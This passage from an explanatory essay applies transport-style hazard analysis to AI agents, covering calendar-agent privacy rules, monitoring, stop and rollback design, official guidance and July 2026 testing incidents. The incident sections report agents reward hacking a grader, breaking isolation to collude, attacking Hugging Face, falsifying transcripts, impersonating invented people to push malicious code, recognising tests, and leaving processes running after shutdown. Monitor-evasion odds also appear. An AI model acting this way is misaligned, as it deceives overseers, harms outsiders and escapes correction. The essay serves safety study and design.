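| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking ends before the aircraft slows to taxiing speed | The user leaves the agent's access open after the task is finished |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. Sending an email is over at once, so the example uses access instead.

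Finally, analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe action. A common cause is a wrong "process model", the controller's internal picture of the situation. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed because its computer shut off the thrusters while the craft was still above the ground. Vibration from the landing legs had produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer treated the craft as landed.

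The calendar agent could leak the appointment because, for example, its language model doesn't recognise a title as sensitive, or because the user once told it always to explain changes. A better model might help with the first cause but could make the second worse, because it would follow the instruction more reliably. The scenarios must also cover correct actions that have no effect, such as a notice that ends up in Bob's spam folder.

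### From a loss to an enforceable rule

Doshi and colleagues adapt these steps for agents. They list the people affected, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, and the other people at a meeting value timely notice of changes. From these they derive two requirements and then two rules that software can check.

| Loss | Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
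| Private information leaks | Emails about events contain only essential details, unless the user authorises more | Event details are private to anyone not attending, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain details that are private to its recipient |
| People hear of a change too late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event |

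The privacy requirement still calls for a judgement about what is private, which the rule replaces with a check against the list of attendees. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so he may not receive any information about it, even if its title looks harmless.

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept each tool call and enforce the rules. Driverless trains likewise keep protection separate from driving. The software needs a way to identify private data, so the group proposes extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Tools would have to supply labels stating what they can do, whether their data is confidential and whether anyone has verified it.

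The two rules can conflict. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the private appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is derived from private information and must be kept from Bob, yet the other rule requires the agent to tell him. The user can lift the restriction by confirming that the time is not private, and a sensible design would treat the user's agreement to the move as that confirmation. But someone has to notice the conflict first, just as someone has to notice in the metro tables that opening the doors in a fire puts passengers on the track.

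### Blocked, required, allowed or confirmed

The rules sort the agent's actions into four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refuses the action | Private details going into an email |
| Required | Makes sure the action happens | An email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowed | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
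| Confirmed by the user | Waits for an answer | Including private information on purpose |

The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. This would prevent the leak, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so it could never send the notice that the other rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. That seems the best choice here because it removes the hazard by design, leaving the model with no unrelated appointments to disclose.

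Confirmation works only if the user reads the requests. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A user who has to approve every call sees 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. If the other tiers settle all but four calls a day, and any harmful call is among those four, the ratio falls to 19 to one. The user is much more likely to read four requests a day than 200, but never sees a harmful call that the rules wrongly allow.

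Many developers instead use a second language model to check the agent's actions. Doshi and colleagues object that this makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, and that an attacker may need only one success. If a checker misses one attack in 100 and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The checker can also block harmless emails.

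Fixed rules have a similar weakness because they rely on labels. If a tool marks a private event as public, the software will let the details through every time. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need certification or some other check. Labelling is still easier than judging every email, because someone can inspect a label before the agent runs.

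### What the formal model checked

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for any that break a rule. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data went into an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

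The limit matters because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Counting only the order of calls, an agent with three tools can produce 729 sequences of six calls and about 3.5 billion of 20. The search would miss any leak that needs more steps than the limit allows.

The group calls the results preliminary. They come from a model of the system, and the software to enforce the rules on a working agent had been planned but not built. The model shows that this agent can follow both rules and still do useful work, but it doesn't show how often leaks would occur in use.

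Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they consider it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general one. Even three tools can be unsafe in combination. They mention a case on the software platform GitHub in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. An agent may have good reasons to read files and to publish text, so the danger came from doing both.

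### When safeguards lag behind the model

A larger analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), covers agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Its diagram of a typical company, reconstructed from public documents, shows a safety team and a software engineer overseeing the agent, which changes the company's code.

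One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. According to the documents used in the analysis, human review of a flagged session comes about 30 minutes after the session ends. An agent that takes six actions a minute could take another 180 in that time. If the company installs a model that works twice as fast, the number rises to 360, even though the monitoring has not changed. The metro standard could rely on an adequate safeguard remaining adequate from month to month, because a train's top speed does not double that quickly.

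Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from this hazard:

- The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities.
- If they fall behind, the company must detect this and either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.
- If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the damage, and keep it stopped until new safeguards have passed validation.

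These are sound goals, but a company cannot test them until it decides how to measure both the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards. The fixed delay in the monitoring example is easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that a reviewer can still recognise a subtle error in code written by a more capable model.

The group used two other methods alongside STPA. In the first, they treated published safety policies as an early design document and looked for missing controllers. The policies named an authority who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but none who could restrict it. Companies may have such a person without saying so. The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause an accident. For example, one policy team may set the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alarm thresholds.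 If the team relaxes all of them slightly under pressure to work faster, every layer weakens together, which is a common-cause failure without any fault.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice. They did not rank the hazards because they had no operating data, and they say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, so it does not fit an agent that deliberately evades its controls. The study is best read as a list of things for companies to check. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) was similarly meant to help AI companies write a safety case or find gaps in one.

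STPA is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to draft it. Carlucci and colleagues drafted about 250 scenarios this way, verified them, and then used a model to help reduce them to about 30 types. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tools can cite standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of how they reached a result. The paper's own tool creates a blank entry for each combination of a control action and one of the four unsafe types, so the five control actions in the calendar table would produce 20 entries. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but an engineer still has to judge whether the answers make sense.

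### Agent counterparts of physical safeguards

Many safeguards for driverless machines have rough equivalents for AI agents, but there is much less evidence for the equivalents than for platform doors or train brakes.

| Physical safeguard | Agent counterpart | How it can fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Permissions | The agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use | A formal model of one calendar agent |
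| Emergency stop | Revoked access | The agent still holds a valid pass, or a process it started keeps running | Scenarios from hazard analysis |
| Fallback state | Rollback to an earlier version | Other systems or people have already used the result | Scenarios from hazard analysis |
| Control centre | Approval requests | People approve without reading | Research on security warnings, and experiments with vehicles |
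| Event recorder | Action log | Nobody reads the entry in time | Companies' own descriptions of their monitoring |

Permissions limit which tools and data an agent can use. IMDA distinguishes this range of possible actions from autonomy, which is how freely the agent can choose among them. A company can reduce either. An agent that follows a detailed procedure but can delete a database is still dangerous if it makes a mistake, so limiting permissions is usually the stronger safeguard. But the calendar agent needed permission to send email and caused harm by using it.

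Revoking an AI agent's access can take longer to work than pressing a stop button. Carlucci and colleagues describe a case in which someone changes the permissions but the agent keeps a pass issued earlier. If passes last an hour and a user withdraws access at 2 p.m., the agent could keep reading the calendar until 3 p.m. A stop command may also depend on the agent's cooperation, or end the agent but leave other processes running. A company should therefore test whether the actions stop, just as a metro builder has to test the train's brakes as well as the sensor.

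Stopping an agent can itself do damage. If an agent moves a meeting by deleting the old calendar entry and then creating a new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves the meeting off the calendar. Rollback can restore the meeting, but it can't reverse the effect of an email that someone has already read. An agent that takes irreversible actions needs a safeguard before it acts, and IMDA recommends human approval for such steps.

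An agent's approval requests pass decisions to a person, as a driverless vehicle's requests pass them to a control centre. Doshi and colleagues argue that too many requests lead people to approve out of habit. They cite *Security Fatigue* (Stanton and colleagues, 2016) but have not yet measured the effect in people who supervise agents. The claim is plausible and consistent with the Coventry experiment, in which people mostly followed the vehicle's own message about whether it needed help. Carlucci and colleagues identify a similar risk in code review, where a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code may only confirm what the agent intended.

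IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If someone approves 200 requests in a row at two seconds each, they are probably not reading them. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret because the agent may simply be making good requests. An organisation could check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request that a careful person would refuse.

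A log helps investigators afterwards, but it protects nobody unless someone acts on it, as with the Yokohama train's record of its dead wire. In the monitoring that Carlucci and colleagues describe, automated filters pass only tens of cases a week to human reviewers, so a harmful action that the filters miss may stay in the log unread.

### What official bodies have published

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance described here, a framework launched on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable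 for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA asks organisations to limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, install technical controls and prepare users. It describes four degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to checking afterwards. It also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. Version 1.5 adds advice on managing changes because a small change can have a large effect, a problem that Western Australia's mining code also addressed.

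The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, and says guidance will follow. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked for comments on how to secure agents. The law firm Pillsbury expects the work to extend to testing and assurance, and thinks it could eventually influence purchasing rules and regulators.

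France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on AI agents and data protection, and its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

None of these bodies is known to have issued a table like those in the metro standard, which match each hazard to possible safeguards. Singapore has most of the material for one. Its framework covers five types of harm, which Mondaq lists as erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. But IMDA describes the risks and the measures in separate chapters and arranges the measures by what an organisation should do, so a reader who starts with a data breach has to work out which measures apply. IMDA also cites the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency,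 whose title suggests it is more likely to contain such a table.

A useful hazard table would probably have to cover one class of agent at a time, such as agents that manage calendars and email. The IEC could list a metro's hazards partly because it excluded main-line railways. A list for every kind of agent would be either too general to help the designer of a calendar agent or too long to use.

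## Whether the approach holds for agents acting across many systems

Doshi and colleagues gave their calendar agent three tools. An agent that can reach email, payments, code and other agents is much harder to analyze for hazards. Suppose a small wholesaler has an office agent that answers email, pays suppliers, updates the stock database, edits the web shop's code and negotiates with the suppliers' own agents. An analyst could examine any one of these jobs with the methods engineers use for trains and trucks. But a misread email can lead to a payment, and other companies own most of the systems involved.

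### Two incidents in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these found a way to contact one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to trick the program that would mark their work. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the marking worked. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

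Those 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 that had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, even though their written reasoning showed they recognised that it was outside their task.

The investigation was short for an incident of this size. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says any important removal is noted in the text.

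The other incident took place at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models on a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

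| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares are poor estimates of how often this would happen elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some task descriptions also contained errors that made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, although agents overstepped in some correctly described runs too. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction. However, a second testing firm reported similar behaviour on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so the result was not limited to one laboratory.

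### Seven conditions

The methods from transport work best when seven conditions hold. The table compares a driverless metro with the calendar agent and the wholesaler's agent.

| Condition | Metro | Calendar agent | Wholesaler's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded environment | Yes, a closed track | Mostly, though email can go anywhere | No |
| Functions that engineers can list | Yes | Yes | The tools, but not all their combinations |
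| Known fallback state | Usually a stop | Finish or undo the last change | Depends on what is half done |
| Safeguards that fail independently | Achievable | Achievable, with rules enforced outside the agent | Doubtful |
| Supervisor with time to act | Often, if staff are free | Yes, most changes can wait | Only if software pauses the agent first |
| One authority answerable for the whole | Yes | Mostly, the employer | No |
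| System stays as assessed | For years | Until someone changes the model or a tool | Rarely for long |

Both incidents broke the boundary condition. OpenAI's intended boundary failed, while AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools and had not expected them to use it against people. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This follows the mining approach of keeping the machine and the public apart. The wholesaler cannot do the same, because an office agent is useless without email or a bank connection, but it could restore part of the boundary by capping payments and limiting them to known suppliers.

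The danger often comes from using one tool after another, so a review has to cover sequences of tools as well as individual ones. Three tools make six ordered pairs, which a review group could discuss in an afternoon. Forty tools make 1,560 ordered pairs and 59,280 sequences of three different tools, too many to discuss one at a time. Analysts would have to sort them into types and could miss a dangerous combination within a type that looks harmless.

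Independence suffered most in the OpenAI case. Every agent's isolation depended on the same infrastructure, so its failure affected all of them, as the shared positioning fault did in the mine example. The agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones. A log protects a company from an agent only if the agent cannot change it. The recorder on the Yokohama train could go unread, but the train could not write false entries in it.

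AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. At OpenAI, people could not have followed the agents by reading their messages, because reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours.

Nobody is responsible for everything the wholesaler's agent can affect. The bank is responsible for the payment system, the model's developer for the model, and each supplier for its own agent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, start their questions about AI with "What is the system?", which is hard to answer here. Defining the system as the model omits the bank, while including the suppliers' agents would require the wholesaler to analyse software it has never seen.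 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers the companies that develop the most advanced models but not businesses that build products on them, so its safety cases would not cover the wholesaler's setup. In Yokohama, two companies disagreed about who was in charge of the design even though they met regularly, and an agent's user may never have met most of the companies involved.

The last condition fails even when nobody makes a mistake, because a new model can be worse than the old one in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on staying within its authority, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's tests caught the change, but a wholesaler whose AI supplier updates the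 model overnight would have to run its own tests. Judgements about safeguards also go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision soon enough.

### Stopping halfway through a payment

Stopping usually makes a train safer, but an agent that stops in the middle of a job can leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun.

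Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier €4,000. Its agent marks the invoice as paid, orders the bank transfer and emails the supplier. If someone stops the agent after the first step, the books show a payment that never happened. Changing the order does not help much. If the agent orders the transfer first and is stopped before it updates the books, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid when it restarts and pays it again. Even the calendar agent has this problem, because stopping it after it moves a meeting but before it emails the attendees breaks the rule that Doshi and colleagues wrote to keep people informed.

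Within a single database, engineers use transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A stop halfway does no damage because the database discards the unfinished group. But the wholesaler's books, the bank and the supplier's inbox have three different owners, and no ordinary transaction covers all of them. Engineers can have each system guarantee that it can complete its part before any of them acts. But if the coordinating program stops after receiving those guarantees and before sending the final instruction, the other systems may have to keep the affected records locked until somebody intervenes.

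A simpler safeguard is to give every payment order a unique reference, so that the bank can reject a second order with the same one. This prevents the double payment, but to catch the payment that never went out, the wholesaler also needs a program that regularly compares the books with the bank statement.

| Action | What a reversal can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one database | The stored data | Decisions people made from the wrong data |
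| Bank transfer | The balance, if the recipient returns the money | Missed deadlines, or money that a fraudster has moved on |
| Email | Nothing, though a correction may help | What the recipient now knows |
| Published code | The public copy | Copies that others have downloaded or run |
| Request to another company's agent | Steps that the other company agrees to undo | Anything that agent has already passed on |

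Most of these reversals are new actions that need someone else's cooperation. After its incident, AISI worked with the code-hosting platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had approached. That cleaned up the site, but later agents had already used some of the material.

A company therefore needs an ordinary stop and an emergency stop. With an ordinary stop, the agent finishes or undoes its current transaction first, much as a London train continues to the next platform when an alarm goes off between stations. An emergency stop cuts the agent off immediately and is for cases when the agent is the danger. Conventional software outside the agent should then handle the unfinished step, because an agent that has just tried to deceive someone should not be trusted to do it.

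Emergency stops disrupt more work as the fleet grows. If 1,000 agents each spend 5% of their time in the middle of a payment, stopping all of them at once leaves about 50 payments half finished. AISI did not face this problem because nobody depended on its exercises. An agent's effects can also continue after it is cut off. METR found that some agents had left automatic processes that sent information to the others after their own runs ended. Somebody has to check the surroundings before choosing the fallback, as with the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it.

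### Keep the agent narrow

Doshi and colleagues favour narrow agents because precise safety requirements are hard to write for general ones. They argue that a narrow agent is easier to secure and can still do useful work such as rescheduling meetings. They would give up some autonomy in return for guarantees, and they think agents may not be appropriate in some high-stakes settings.

This position is attractive because it does not depend on what the model is trying to do. If software outside the agent blocks every payment to an unknown account, it does so whether the payment results from a mistake, a trick by an outsider or deliberate misconduct. Bellay, Balint and colleagues of Battelle, an American research organisation, similarly propose drawing on human safety practice and looking at the whole system more than at the alignment of each agent. Banks already treat employees this way, and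 do not let even a cashier with a spotless record open the vault alone.

For Doshi's purposes, an agent is narrow only if its tools and data are limited. Every agent involved in the July incidents had a narrow task but wide access, because the instruction "solve this exercise" limits neither tools nor data. The incidents therefore support the case for narrow agents, provided that companies apply it to access as well as to tasks.

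A harder problem is that several agents with narrow powers can together act like one with wide powers. Suppose a company has separate agents for calendars, travel and payments. The calendar agent moves a meeting, the travel agent rebooks a flight, and the payment agent pays an €80 fee. The new flight clashes with another appointment, so the calendar agent moves the meeting back. Each agent follows its own rules, but after 20 rounds the company has spent €1,600 on changing one flight. A limit on total fees would stop this particular loop, but someone has to analyse the three agents together to see that it is needed, and Doshi's formal check covered only one agent.

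Companies may also refuse to use only narrow agents. The wholesaler bought a general agent because it did not want to pay for five separate ones and connect them. This commercial objection does not make the general agent safer, but it suggests that guarantees for narrow agents will not address much of the actual risk.

### Argue the case and keep watching

A second group would replace the fixed list of hazards with safety cases and continuous monitoring. The driverless car industry made the same change because nobody could list every street scene in advance.

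The most detailed plan comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposes structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery undermines the safety case, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every run that relied on that case.

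Several of these measures address problems from earlier cases. The dissenting report is meant to counter the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises in safety cases, and it goes beyond what UL 4600 requires of a carmaker. The automatic pause addresses the problem of the unanswered call at Clapham Common. It also fits Bainbridge's advice that a system should shut itself down when doing so causes little disruption. That condition holds for a training run but, as the payment example shows, is less true of an agent at work.

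The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only training. They therefore do not show that the method works for an agent with access to a customer's bank account. In November OpenAI described a wider scheme, with several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It said the Hugging Face attack had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone. However, the plans still do not include Wilkinson's independent regulator. All the reviewers who can stop a run work for OpenAI, and their veto is of little use if using it would end their careers.

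Some evidence suggests that safety engineering can handle a general system. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has led safety audits of drones and nuclear plants, also led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system. She developed a framework for it that compares what a model can do with an assessment of the risks, and AI laboratories now widely use this framework, according to the AI Now Institute. Her work shows that a risk assessment can start from a model's abilities when nobody can list its uses, but it is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety cases.

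Other safety engineers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers' safety cases for the most advanced AI have drifted from established practice and are weaker as a result. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as in aviation, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

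Evidence about monitoring is thin. OpenAI tested an improved monitoring system by replaying a small number of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model had tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. The result was minor, but a security team would still want to know about the attempt. Replays also test only misconduct that someone has already found. ISO 21448 calls these known unsafe scenarios, but a monitor is needed to catch the unknown ones.

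### When the agent looks for a way round

The pessimistic view is that hazard analysis stops working once a system can search for ways around its safeguards, or once nobody can state what the system must not do. No single author here makes the whole argument, but different authors support parts of it.

Integrity levels and layers of protection both treat failure as something that happens at a certain rate. They therefore depend on failures being undirected, as when a wire breaks. Suppose three barriers each stop 99 attempts in 100. A single blind attempt gets through all three one time in a million. Now suppose an agent can make 500 attempts at each barrier and keep whatever progress it makes, but its run ends the first time monitoring catches a failed attempt. Its chance of getting through all three then depends almost entirely on how likely the monitoring is to catch each failed attempt.

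| Failed attempts that monitoring catches | Chance of getting past all three barriers |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 730,000 |

In these invented figures, even a mediocre monitor makes a large difference, which supports OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring. But the figures assume one agent working alone. If 700 agents share what they learn, and catching one does not stop the rest, they will almost certainly get past all three barriers even when monitoring catches half of their failed attempts. The table also assumes that the monitor receives an accurate record of what happened, and the falsified transcripts at OpenAI are a reason to doubt that. A company should therefore pause the whole group when it catches one agent, and keep its monitoring records where the agents cannot access them.

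The other half of the argument concerns requirements. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes the agents' conduct as "genie behavior", an apt term because the genies of folklore grant a wish as worded and ignore what the person obviously meant. A new employee would know without being told not to invent fake colleagues to get a document approved. Employers never had to write down most such rules, so there is no existing list to copy.

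Some people building these systems share the worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. In November, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed limits on how far such systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each new threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Neither statement is about hazard analysis, and OpenAI continues to sell agents, but both imply that today's safeguards should not be relied on beyond some level of ability.

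The July incidents do not prove the pessimists right. Nothing of the kind happened in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment. Both incidents involved hacking exercises, which reward the kind of persistence that caused the trouble. Ordinary safeguards also worked. The maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. But AISI says the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, the safeguard Bainbridge found people worst at providing.

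### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute between Doshi's group and the advocates of safety cases is mostly about how much a narrow agent can do. Someone could build the enforcement software that Doshi and colleagues have only modelled, run it on working agents in a real office, and count how many breaches occur and how many useful jobs it blocks. Repeating the test with several such agents connected would be more revealing. If breaches stay near zero, companies have little excuse for giving one agent access to everything. If connected agents cause trouble that none of them causes alone, keeping each agent narrow is not enough, and somebody has to make a safety case for the whole system.

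Advocates of safety cases and pessimists disagree mainly about whether monitoring detects misconduct before the harm is done. A useful measure is the time from an agent's first unsanctioned action to the first alert, which was up to three days in AISI's case. Companies could plant harmless violations and publish how long each took to trigger an alert. They could also record who or what discovered each real incident. Discoveries by a dedicated monitor would support the safety case, while discoveries by luck or by the victim would count against it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the results. Aviation and railways learned a great deal this way, and it seems to be the cheapest improvement available.

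It also matters whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. This account is second-hand, from a podcast, but worrying if true. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 2% of ordinary tasks and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, and a safety case based on that figure would understate the risk twentyfold. Only records from real use can expose the difference, so a company would have to start the agent with limited permissions and extend them as the records accumulate.

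A test could also show whether anyone can write adequate requirements for a general agent. Before a company deploys one, two separate teams could each list everything it must not do. A year later, an outsider would count how many of the actual incidents broke a rule on either list. If most did, the problem is enforcement, which engineers know how to improve. If most broke no written rule, the pessimists are right about general agents. AISI's 19 actions are mixed evidence. Nobody had written a rule beforehand against sending or publishing anything outside the exercise, but such a rule would probably have covered most of them without interfering with the exercise. The wholesaler's agent has to write to outsiders and persuade them all day, so its rule would have to separate honest bargaining from deceit, which is much harder to put into a form that software can check.
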